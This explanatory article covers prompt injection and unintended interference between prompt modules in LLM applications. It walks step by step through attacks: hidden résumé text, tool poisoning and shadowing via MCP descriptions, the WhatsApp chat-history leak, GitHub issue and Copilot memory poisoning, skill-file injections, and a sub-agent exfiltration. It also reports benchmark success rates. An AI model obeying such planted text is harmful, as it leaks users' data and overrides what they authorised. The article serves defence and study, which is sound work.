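# Prompt injection and unintended interference in applications built from several prompts

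## How an application is built from several prompts

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Developers turn the model into a product largely by writing instructions for it in ordinary language. A simple chatbot may need only a paragraph, but larger products, such as coding assistants, use many pieces of text that different people wrote for different purposes, including house rules, tool descriptions, and notes from earlier sessions. Each separately written or maintained piece of instruction text is a *prompt module*, and software whose behaviour depends on several of them is a *multi-prompt application*.

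In an application built from several prompts, one piece of text can change what the model does with another. *Prompt injection* occurs when an adversary plants text to make the model depart from what its user or developer authorised. *Unintended interference* occurs when one harmless module unintentionally changes the effect of another harmless module. Both depend on how the application combines its text.

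In a hypothetical hiring assistant, the model scores each applicant from 1 to 5 using a rubric that the company's recruiters wrote. The communications department maintains a module on the tone of emails to applicants. An outside vendor supplies a résumé reader, which turns PDF files into text. A memory file holds notes from earlier sessions, such as one manager's preference for people who can start immediately. An email tool sends invitations or rejections. The model reads text from all these sources together, along with the résumé, which the applicant wrote.

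### The context window and its messages

All the information the model has about this applicant and the company's wishes is in its *context window*, the single sequence of text that it reads before it produces its next output. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word, and a model can process only a fixed maximum number of them at once.

Applications usually arrange the text as a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, gives each message a role according to its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs. The developer role was previously called "system", according to an earlier version (OpenAI, 2024), and many people still say *system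 prompt* for the standing instructions that an application's makers supply. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) uses the term that way, for built-in text on persona and conventions that users typically cannot modify.

A system or developer message lists the available tools, with a *tool description* of what each one does and when to call it. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation as a tool message and calls the model again. A model that runs in such a loop is an *agent*. So when the hiring assistant opens a résumé, the applicant's words arrive in a tool message, later in the same sequence of messages that contains the rubric.

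OpenAI also ranks the roles by authority. Tool messages and quoted text have no authority by default, so a model should treat a sentence in a résumé as information and never as an order. Models have to learn this rule in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

### The kinds of module

Standing instructions can be long, and they often combine several parts. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the system prompts of three coding agents and counted 1,490 lines for Anthropic's Claude Code, 298 for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 245 for Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code's prompt had grown gradually as separately developed subsystems were combined into one text. Gemini CLI builds its prompt at run time, using functions that write the parts according to which features are on, so Mason had to write a renderer to see the whole prompt.

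The prompt for OpenDev, the agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), is built from sections that each have a condition. At start-up, a composer checks the conditions, drops the sections whose conditions fail, sorts the rest by priority and joins them. The version of the agent that only reasons gets fewer sections. Its designers left out the guidance on tools to avoid biasing it toward acting too soon, which suggests that they expected a section to affect behavior outside its own subject.

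Users add their own text to what the vendor ships, often as *persona and rule files*. OpenClaw, an open-source autonomous assistant, keeps a persona in a file named SOUL.md and working rules in AGENTS.md. According to its *System prompt*, OpenClaw places these and several other files in the context on every turn, except for a few that it includes only under certain conditions. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the persona text is already in the context when the turn begins, so the agent does not choose to read it. Nous Research's *Prompt assembly* describes a similar stack for another agent, with identity first, then the project's rule files, then a list of skills and a snapshot of memory.

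A *skill* is a folder of task instructions, sometimes with scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skill loads in three stages. At start-up, the agent loads only each skill's name and a short description into its system prompt. If the model selects a skill for a request based on that description, it opens the skill's file and the full instructions enter the context. Supplementary files load only when those instructions refer to them. When a script runs, only its output enters the context, never its source code.

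Tool descriptions can also come from outside the company. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for outside servers to offer tools to a model. It saves developers from writing a separate connection for every pairing of application and tool, but it also allows a third party's tool description to appear in the same context as the company's own rules.

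*Retrieved documents*, such as web pages, emails or the résumé, are not meant as instructions, but like instructions they are text. *Memory* is text that the agent or its user saved earlier, and it can affect a score months later. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* distinguishes user-level memory files, which typically load at every launch, from project-level ones, which load only when the agent starts in that project's folder.

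The mixture also changes while the agent works. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) treats the context as the result of an assembly function, C = A(c₁, …, cₙ), whose inputs include instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool descriptions and outputs, memory records and the current query. For an agent, the application repeats that assembly many times, and *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) adds that it also compresses the material. By default, OpenClaw cuts each injected file at 12,000 characters and all of them together at 60,000. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, replaces old parts of a long history with summaries. The model can therefore receive less of a module, or receive it alongside different text, even if nobody has edited the module.

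*Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a working agent as a collection of decisions about context, "stacked in layers, made at different times, often by different hands". The hiring assistant's context has at least four authors, not counting the applicant.

### One context or a chain of calls

Modules can also be placed in separate calls to the model. The hiring assistant could score the applicant in one call, which includes the rubric and the résumé, and write the email in a second, which includes the tone module and the score. The second call receives the first call's output but not the rubric or the résumé. Editing the tone module then can't affect the score, because the scoring call doesn't include that module. A line in the résumé can still affect the score, and if the first call also passes on a written summary of the applicant, the line may reach the second call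 as part of that summary.

Agents often separate contexts by delegating work to sub-agents. A sub-agent starts with a fresh context and its own system prompt, does part of the work and reports back. The degree of separation varies. OpenClaw gives its sub-agents AGENTS.md and the tools file but withholds the persona and memory files. In OpenHands, a sub-agent has its own conversation but shares its parent's workspace. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) notes that agents in one system may observe one another's outputs and sometimes share a memory. A skill's author can also request a separate context through an optional field at the top of the skill file, but Li and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't require applications to honour the request.

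### Why attention draws no line between modules

Within a single context there is no such separation, and the reason lies in how the models work. They are transformers, whose central operation is *self-attention*. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process token *i* it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to that point, and turns the results into weights:

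aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and the sum runs over every token *m* from the first to *i*. The model then blends the values of all those tokens in proportion to their weights, and repeats this through many layers. An exponential is never zero, so every earlier token gets some weight, however small. Some models limit certain layers to a window of recent tokens, but that limit depends on distance, not on module boundaries. When the assistant produces an applicant's score, the sum includes tokens from both the tone module and the rubric.

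A heading such as "Email tone" only adds more tokens to the model's input. Models learn from many training documents that a heading marks a change of subject, and they usually act accordingly. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, call the heading a writing convention rather than the kind of boundary a programming language uses to keep names in different parts of a program from colliding. OpenClaw's developers take a similar view of the safety section in their prompt, which they describe as "advisory". They refer operators who want enforcement to tool permissions, approvals and sandboxes.

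The markers that separate messages by role are harder to forge than headings, since the application inserts them and an outsider normally cannot, but they do not always determine how a model represents the text internally. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages of web text under each of five role markers, so that only the marker differed. Then they took 200 real conversations and put text in the style of a user under the marker for tool output. If the probes' results had depended only on the marker, they would have assigned "user" a probability near zero. They assigned it 76–88% across four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

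In a closer study of one of those models, passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% under the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% under the marker for user text. The probes measure how a model represents text internally, not how it acts on it, and Ye and colleagues did not examine larger models. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that role markers reliably separate one kind of text from another.

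Shared attention means that prompt modules are not guaranteed to stay separate, but, as Lin and Liu say, it does not prove that they leak into one another in any particular system. A tiny attention weight may change nothing in the output, and a well-trained model may keep tone and scoring apart in every case tested. Complete separation would also be undesirable, because the model has to apply the rubric to the résumé to produce a score. A programmer who declares a variable inside one function knows, without running the program, that another function cannot change it by accident. Someone writing a prompt module has no comparable assurance and must measure whether modules interfere, as Lin and Liu did with a job-scoring agent, where they found a small shift.

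### How four open-source systems compose and test their text

Lin and Liu's survey of four open-source agents suggests that developers do little of that measuring. OpenClaw and career-ops, a pipeline for evaluating job advertisements, rely on conventions in markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. OpenHands uses Jinja2, a template engine that fills in text files and joins them. The coding assistant aider stores its prompts as strings in Python classes that inherit text from a common base class.

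| System | How it composes text | Prompt files | Tests that Lin and Liu found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Markdown files, joined by convention | Persona and skill files, plus over 10,000 community skills | Manual only |
| career-ops | Markdown files, joined by convention | 18 mode files and a general rule file | Automatic checks of structure |
| OpenHands | Jinja2 templates | 51 templates | Whether the templates render |
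| aider | Python class inheritance | 19 prompt files | Whether the program can parse replies |

These mechanisms differ considerably for the programmer but very little for the model, which receives both templates and inherited strings as text in its context window. Lin and Liu see practice maturing from conventions, through templates and classes, to external prompt-management services, and interpret this as tacit acknowledgment that composing text is fragile. They may be right, but developers also have more ordinary reasons for using templates, such as reuse, and the survey offers no evidence about motives.

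In career-ops, the job categories, scoring rubric and decision thresholds are all written in markdown, and the code handles only input and output. OpenClaw matters most for its scale, with stars from 379,000 GitHub users. Lin and Liu write that it joins skill files into the system prompt at start-up, but by OpenClaw's own account the prompt holds only a compact list of skills, and the model opens a skill's file when it needs it. Fewer skills are therefore loaded into one context than the size of the catalogue suggests, though nothing separates the loaded skills from each other.

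The column on tests also needs qualifying. Wang and colleagues report that OpenHands runs daily tests with real models on jobs such as handling files and browsing, at $0.50 to $3 a run. These tests check much more than whether templates render. Aider has a benchmark of 225 programming exercises that compares models with one another. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes the benchmark's prompt as a combination of several components. OpenClaw automatically compares some of its assembled prompts with stored copies, which shows a developer that the wording has changed but not whether the agent now acts differently. OpenClaw's *Writing and adding tests* lists tests that are still missing, including tests of whether the agent picks the right skill and whether it then follows the steps.

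A daily run on real tasks may well catch a module that breaks the agent outright. It is poorly suited to detecting a small change in one module's behavior after an edit to another, and Lin and Liu found no test for such changes in any of the four systems.

### Two ways to change an applicant's score

Suppose an applicant to the invented company has three years of experience, but the rubric requires five. The hiring assistant, which has everything in one context, gives the applicant a score of 3. The company invites applicants who score 4 or more.

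In one scenario, the applicant adds a line to the résumé, in white type on a white page, asking any screening software for a high mark. A recruiter who opens the PDF sees nothing unusual, but the résumé reader extracts the line with the rest of the text, and the application appends it all to the conversation as a tool message. The model should treat the line as information about the document, but it follows the line as an instruction and returns a 4. This is *indirect prompt injection*, which arrives through content the application reads.

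In the other version, the résumé contains no injected instructions. A communications officer thinks the company's recent refusals sound cold, and adds a sentence to the tone module asking the assistant to be warm and to dwell on each applicant's strengths. The officer intends this only for emails. But the sentence is also in the context when the model applies the rubric, so the strengths now count for more than the two missing years, and the score is 4. Nobody attacked the application, and each module is sensible by itself. An engineer who suspected the edit would score the same résumé with the old tone module and with the new one. The rubric would be her *focal module*, the one whose behaviour she measures while she changes the others.

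Without such a comparison the recruiter sees a 4 in both versions, and cannot tell from the number which text produced it.

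## Prompt injection and the components it enters through

Any prompt injection has an adversary, a victim, a channel and a goal. The applicant with the line of white text attacks the company through the résumé reader to get an interview. Even if the communications officer's edit does similar damage to its victim, it is not an injection because it has no adversary.

Whether a text is an injection depends on what somebody authorised, so a person who has only the text may be unable to tell. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe a document that contains an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. If a user asks an agent to summarise the document, the agent should treat the instruction as part of the material and not follow it. If the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it should send the report.

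### The first demonstrations

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3. Goodside asked it to translate an English sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to output a certain phrase, and GPT-3 output the phrase. It did the same when the request included a long warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the developer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a carelessly written program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database executes part of the input as if the programmer had written it.

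Databases avoid this problem by receiving the command and the data separately, so the database never treats data as a command. Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current architectures. That fits how self-attention works, since it processes the whole input as a single sequence of tokens.

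On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Members of the public soon used prompt injection to make it repeat its own instructions, and one person got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

### Jailbreaking, and direct and indirect injection

People often call prompt injection *jailbreaking*, which properly means getting a model to produce what its safety training would have it refuse. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves his distinction. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted input to its developer's trusted prompt. Willison's definition of prompt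 injection requires that joining. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* adds that a jailbreak targets training that the model carries into every product, whereas an injection exploits how one application combines its text.

The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" are still used loosely. Google, for instance, describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot. The two overlap when the attacker is also the user. Someone who types text into a company's support bot to make it drop the developer's instructions is performing a direct prompt injection, with the developer as victim. If the text also defeats the model's safety training, it is a jailbreak too. The attack on the Twitter bot was a direct injection.

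In the *indirect* form, the attacker never touches the application, and the user is the likely victim rather than the likely attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when chatbots were beginning to search the web. They attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, as well as code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the user's open page from a sidebar in the Edge browser, and they found that text on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see it. They also observed that an attacker could often state just a goal and leave the model to work out how to persuade the user. They demonstrated these attacks but did not report success rates.

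The definition has since widened along with the applications. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, includes instructions planted in the tools a model uses as well as in its data, and notes that an attack may need no user input. In October 2025 OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post reproduced in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025).

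### Six routes into the context

An attacker can inject prompts through each kind of component in a multi-prompt application. These routes differ in how much the attacker must control and how long a successful injection lasts.

| Route | What the attacker must control | When the text enters the context | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document or email | A page, file or message that the application will read | When the application retrieves it | Normally the current session |
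| Tool result | A record that an honest tool returns, or the tool's server | After the tool runs | Normally the current session |
| Tool description | A server that the user has connected | When the application loads its list of tools, before any of them runs | Every session until the user disconnects the server |
| Skill file | A skill that the user installs, or a line in it | The description at start-up, the body when the model selects the skill | Every session that uses the skill |
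| Memory | Any text that the model reads while it is able to save memories | In later sessions, when the application loads the memory | Until somebody deletes the entry |
| Message from another agent | Text that some other agent in the system reads | When that agent delegates work or reports back | The receiving agent's session, or longer if it saves the text |

The rows overlap in practice. An agent usually receives a web page as a tool result, and a poisoned page can be the first step in poisoning the agent's memory.

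### Documents, emails and tool results

An attacker can publish a web page for almost nothing, but someone's agent still has to read it. Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to push such pages up the search rankings, as sellers of dubious goods already do. Email is more direct because the attacker chooses the recipient, who doesn't have to request the message. Greshake and colleagues also raised the possibility that an assistant that both reads and sends email could forward the planted text to other mailboxes, like a computer worm. Email assistants have since become a standard target for research. Chang and colleagues describe LLMail-Inject, a public contest that collected 208,095 distinct attack texts against one such assistant.

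To attack through tool results, an attacker may need only to add a record where a legitimate tool will find it, without controlling a page or server. Chang and colleagues summarise a case involving GitHub, a site where programmers store code and outsiders can report faults as public "issues". The attacker wrote an issue that looked like an ordinary fault report but contained an instruction. A user asked an agent connected to GitHub through MCP to deal with the issue. The agent followed the instruction, collected information from the user's private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one.

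Every component in that chain worked as intended. The server returned the issue accurately, and the agent had to read it closely because the user had asked the agent to act on it. Similarly, the hiring assistant has to read a résumé but can't safely follow instructions in it.

### Tool descriptions

A tool description reaches the model earlier and with more apparent authority, because the user expects a server to explain its tools and the model has to rely on those explanations to use them. In April 2025, Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, showed how an attacker can exploit this. In the attack, which its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) calls *tool poisoning*, a server's operator puts instructions for the model into a tool description, while the user typically sees only a simplified version.

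The first test used Cursor, a popular coding agent, and a tool that supposedly added two numbers. After reading the tool's poisoned description, the agent opened a configuration file and a private login key on the user's computer and passed their contents to the tool as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the whole input.

In the second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trustworthy server for sending email and to a malicious server with an adding tool. The adding tool's description contained instructions about the email tool. When the user asked for an email, the agent sent it to the attacker, even though the user had named a different recipient. The adding tool never had to run. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*. It works because the descriptions from all connected servers are in the same context, as the tone module and the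 rubric are.

Others have since described variants. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, adds shadowing through a malicious tool's responses, and tool descriptions that get the agent to include an extra parameter, such as a hidden copy recipient, when it calls another server's tool. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a variant that stays inactive until a chosen phrase, perhaps as ordinary as a thank-you, comes up in conversation, and then has the model forward everything up to that point. Someone who tested the tool without using the phrase would find nothing wrong.

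### From an approved tool to a leaked chat history

A week after its first report, Invariant Labs published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), which describes a complete attack on Cursor that combined shadowing with a change of description. The agent is connected to a trusted server that reads and sends the user's WhatsApp messages. The user then adds a second server, whose only tool returns a fact of the day.

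The fact-of-the-day tool has a harmless description at installation, and the user approves it. The second time the server starts, it supplies a new description. Some MCP applications of the time showed users the initial description but did not report later changes, so the old approval carried over. The new description instructs the model to use the WhatsApp server's sending tool differently, by addressing messages to a different number and including the results of any earlier request for the user's chats.

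Nothing happens until the user next asks the agent to send a message. The agent then calls the trusted WhatsApp tool, with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat history appended to the text. Cursor asks the user to confirm. The dialog shows a raw phone number, which few people would check against their contacts, and what looks like a one-word greeting, because the rest of the message is out of view to the right. The user approves, and WhatsApp delivers the history to the attacker. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't prevent the leak, because the history is sent as an ordinary message from the user's account.

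The fact-of-the-day tool never ran under its new description. Invariant Labs points out that a sandbox around the malicious server's code would not have helped, because the attack consisted entirely of text that the model read. The agent could leak only chats that an earlier call had already brought into its context. The attack was a demonstration in a real product against the company's own test account, with no reported theft and no count of failed attempts.

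Two days later Invariant Labs added a version with no malicious server. The attacker needed only the victim's phone number, and sent a message that the agent would read when it listed recent chats. The message caused the agent to leak the victim's contacts. This was somewhat harder than the first attack, whose text failed until the researchers adapted it to the surrounding data. They suspected that models give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, possibly because of training, and that results are less prominent in the context.

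*MCPTox* (2025), a set of tests for tool poisoning, reports that attack texts written for other channels became much less effective when moved into tool descriptions. An attack text apparently has to suit the place where the model finds it. An application that has withstood poisoned web pages may therefore still be vulnerable to poisoned tool descriptions, and only a test of that channel would reveal it.

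### Skill files

A skill file consists entirely of instructions. A defence can reasonably treat an instruction in a résumé as suspect, because a résumé shouldn't contain any, but users install a skill for its instructions. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this difficulty. It adds malicious instructions to 23 skills, for jobs such as editing presentations and handling payments, and pairs them with realistic user tasks to make 202 cases. In the basic version, the attacker controls only some text in the body of the file.

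Of the 202 cases, 76 use instructions that no agent should follow, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. The other 126 are *contextual*, meaning that the instruction would be fine in some organisations. For example, one line added to the presentation skill tells the agent to send a backup of every changed file to an outside server. Whether this is theft or a legitimate backup depends on who owns the server. Schmotz and colleagues therefore ran these cases under three conditions: no policy, a policy in the system prompt that authorised the action, and one that forbade it.

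They tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models from around late 2025, each in its maker's own coding agent. With no policy, the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, ranged from 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash on the contextual cases. Those figures probably overstate the failure, since an agent that hasn't been told to avoid a backup server could reasonably use it. That defence doesn't apply to the plainly harmful instructions, for which the success rates on a single attempt ranged from 8.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Trying the harmful line in different places in the file helped the attacker. On a smaller set of injections, GPT-5.2 carried out 38.9% in at least one of five positions, compared with 18.3% on a single attempt.

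The policies had a weak effect. An agent that used them properly would always follow the contextual instruction under the authorising policy and never under the forbidding one. Three of the models followed it an average of 43.1% of the time under the authorising policy and 26.1% under the forbidding one. With no policy the figure was 46.8%, so permission made the agents slightly less likely to follow the instruction. They seem to have responded more to the mention of security than to what the policy allowed.

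Letting the attacker also write one sentence of the skill's short description raised the average success rate for the same three models from 26.1% to 43.7% under the forbidding policy. Putting the harmful action in a script raised success on contextual cases from 53.8% to 71.8%, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. The average gain for scripts given in the paper's text is much larger than its table supports. Newer models may resist better, and the later discussion of training gives current rates. Better resistance to obvious attacks does not remove the difficulty that Schmotz and colleagues identified, because in contextual cases the model needs to know what the organisation permits.

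A person inspecting a skill can miss instructions written in invisible characters. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker who added such instructions to a legitimate skill on security practices from OpenAI's curated collection. A user who opened the file would have seen only the original text, but Claude, Anthropic's model, also received the hidden instructions to run a command of the attacker's choosing.

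### Memory

Once an attacker's instruction is in an agent's memory, the attacker no longer needs the document that carried it there. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, when a plugin could give ChatGPT a memory. Chang and colleagues, several of whom work in Microsoft's Security Response Center, describe a later case in Microsoft's M365 Copilot.

The attacker placed a malicious instruction in an apparently ordinary document about Albert Einstein. When a user asked Copilot to summarize the document, Copilot did so and asked whether the summary was helpful. Answering either yes or no met the attacker's condition, and Copilot stored the instruction in its memory. The instruction persisted across conversations and influenced later answers that contained the user's secrets.

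The summary was complete, so the user had no reason to be suspicious. By the time the harm occurred, the Einstein document was no longer in the context, so an investigator who looked only at that conversation's inputs would not find it. In the hiring assistant, one applicant's résumé could similarly add a note to the company's memory file that alters later applicants' scores. The system might even treat the note as more trustworthy than the résumé, because it would come from the company's own file.

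### Messages between agents

A sub-agent's separate context does not protect it if another agent passes planted text to it, for example in a summary of a résumé. Planted text can also lead an agent to order a sub-agent to do what the attacker wants, as the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in Antigravity, Google's programming environment. In Willison's summary, the attack was in type one pixel high on a web page that posed as a guide to connecting a piece of business software. Google's Gemini model read the guide, gathered credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used a browser sub-agent to open a malicious site, which sent the data out.

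By that account, the attacker had to control one page that the first agent would read. That agent then passed the request to its sub-agent, which carried it out without being deceived, since the task came from a source it would normally obey. Such an effect should end with the sub-agent's session, unless one of the agents writes to a memory they share.

There is less evidence on this route than on the others. Li and colleagues list spread between agents as one way a malicious skill can have effects beyond its own session. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 papers on attacks, only two of which study attacks on multi-agent systems.

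### What researchers found in the wild in 2026

Almost all of these cases are researchers' demonstrations. In 2026 several groups searched for injections that other people had planted, and the open web was the easiest place to look. Google scanned snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and published its findings in April. Most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, requests for better summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away, one of which sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, and Google judged these unsophisticated. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so a few pages might account for the rise.

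For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of the same archive for nearly 4,000 known phrases, and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, which belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. That ratio makes it hard to call the practice widespread, as Khodayari and colleagues do, although a search for known phrases will miss any attack in ordinary language.

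Site operators had put 80.6% of the injections on their own sites, while 1.8% came from visitors' comments and other posts. Many operators wanted to protect their content or expose automated visitors, and the most common template is meant only to make a model return random numbers. Other injections were aimed at customer-support agents or, like the invented résumé, at hiring systems. About 70% of the injections in the wider collection, which included some found through two other search services, were in parts of a page that browsers do not display.

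Khodayari and colleagues then tested a sample of the texts on 13 models, in 5,200 trials that asked for a summary of the page. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Plain text loses the markup that shows, for example, that a sentence came from a comment in the code, so an application that strips out markup may be removing information that helps the model. The low rates reflect the attacks as much as the models, since most of the texts are crude and copied, so they do not show what a patient attacker could achieve.

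Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two campaigns that were more purposeful, which the security company Zscaler documented in July. One used a fake documentation page for a programming library to tell coding agents to fix an error by buying a three-dollar licence key with cryptocurrency. The other used a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, to try to get agents to treat it as the real one. Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent, running it with 26 models. Four made the payment. Two others accepted the fake DeBank, but only when they had no reference to the genuine site.

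It is unclear whether the payment scam ever earned anything from an agent. SC Media reported that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested.

The larger recorded campaigns used skills. Li and colleagues cite one from February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in a large community marketplace to steal credentials, and another that ran through July and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, harvesting login keys and cloud credentials. These figures do not measure prompt injection alone, because a skill can also carry ordinary malicious code in its scripts, and an installation does not necessarily result in theft. They do suggest that criminals saw better returns from skills than from poisoned web pages. A user who installs a skill grants it lasting permissions with a single approval, and the major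 marketplaces require no security review, whereas the author of a poisoned web page has to wait for a susceptible agent to visit.

### Properties that matter for defence

An injection's route alone does not determine which defence will work. Wang and colleagues class an agent's system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieval databases and training data as partly trusted. This is a sensible start, but a skill file doesn't fit neatly into any of these classes, because a stranger writes it and the agent takes it as guidance. Chang and colleagues instead describe each attack by nine properties, including a property only if changing it changes what a defence can do.

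| Property | The two possibilities | Why it matters to a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | The system's policy distrusts the source, or trusts it | Restrictions on untrusted text do not cover a poisoned trusted source |
| Fragmentation | One text holds the whole attack, or several hold parts | A filter that inspects each input alone can miss the combination |
| Visibility | The reviewer's view shows the text, or omits it | Human review fails if the model receives more than the reviewer does |
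| Interpretability | A reviewer can read it directly, or must decode it | The model may understand what a reviewer or filter cannot |
| Conditionality | The instruction always applies, or needs a trigger | A test that does not meet the condition finds nothing |
| Agent state | The attack leaves no lasting change, or alters memory, skills or settings | Deleting the original text may not end the effect |
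| Topic | The instruction departs from the user's subject, or stays on it | An on-topic instruction resembles legitimate content |
| Intended effect | The attack changes which actions occur, or only their details and the output | A list of permitted actions cannot catch a wrong amount or recipient |
| Task completion | The attack spoils the user's task, or leaves it intact | A correct answer does not rule out a side effect |

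The WhatsApp attack shows how much a changed detail can matter. The user asked the agent to send a message, and the agent sent one message with the right tool but the wrong recipient and contents. By these definitions, the attack changed details but not actions. A monitor that checked the sequence of tool calls against the user's request would have missed it. The same monitor might well have stopped the GitHub attack, in which the agent went into private repositories that the task did not call for.

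A prompt injection can leak data without making the model misuse a tool. Chang and colleagues describe a spreadsheet that caused a command-line assistant to include customer data in specially formatted text in its answer. The Mac's Terminal program interpreted the formatting and sent the data out in a network request. Restricting the assistant's tools would not have prevented this, because the assistant only wrote text.

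Properties can also combine to defeat a defence that handles each of them separately. An attack on Devin, a coding agent, was split across two web pages. The first led Devin to make its files available through a local server and to visit the second, which led it to open that server to the internet and reveal the address. In the Copilot case, a defence that limits what untrusted documents can trigger would apply while Copilot read the Einstein document, but it might not apply later, when the stored instruction returned as the system's own memory. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the scope of such defences, not to poor construction, and conclude that an application with a memory also needs controls on what the agent may write there.

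Current tests cover these possibilities unevenly. Chang and colleagues labelled nine benchmarks and found that most concentrate on attacks that are visible, complete in one text, readable, unconditional and without lasting effect. Together, the nine left 13% of the possible pairings of categories untested. Chang and colleagues also altered 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, to give them other properties, and this revealed some successful attacks that the original cases had not. Even if a defence stops nearly every attack on one of these benchmarks, a developer still has to check whether those attacks included anything like a delayed memory or a trusted skill.

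## Training models to rank their sources

The hiring assistant's developer wants the model to follow the rubric but not any instructions in the résumé. Training can teach the model, before any application uses it, to follow instructions from some sources and treat text from others as *data*, which it may quote, summarise or score but shouldn't obey. OpenAI's ranking of message roles is a rule of this kind. Tests can measure how well a model has learned such a rule, even when no attacker is present.

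### Measuring the separation of instructions from data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, define separation by moving a piece of text from one place to another. They treat a model *g* as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task *s*, some data *d* and a *probe* *x*, which is a short request that has nothing to do with the task. They put the probe once in the data and once in the instructions, and compare what the model does:

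sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here g(…) is the model's probability distribution over outputs, D measures how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. If a model just joins its two inputs together, moving the probe changes nothing and the score is zero. A model that never follows instructions in its data will answer the probe when it appears in the task but only process it as text when it appears in the data, so its score is high.

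Nobody can compute this directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore look for a *witness*, a word that almost certainly appears if the model executes the probe and almost never appears otherwise. In one of their cases, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called, so the witness is "murder". A model that answers "negative" without adding "murder" has treated the probe as data.

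The practical score counts only the cases in which the witness appears when the probe is among the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the witness is absent when the probe is in the data. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are data. Its separation score is 20/80, or 25%. Its *utility*, which measures whether it can answer the probes at all, is 80/100, or 80%.

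On 9,160 such cases, nine models available in 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Larger models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, perhaps because a more capable model can easily do both tasks at once. These scores are somewhat unfair because Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to answer users. When the prompt stated which block to obey, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, though it had helped to generate the test. Further training, or *fine-tuning*, raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

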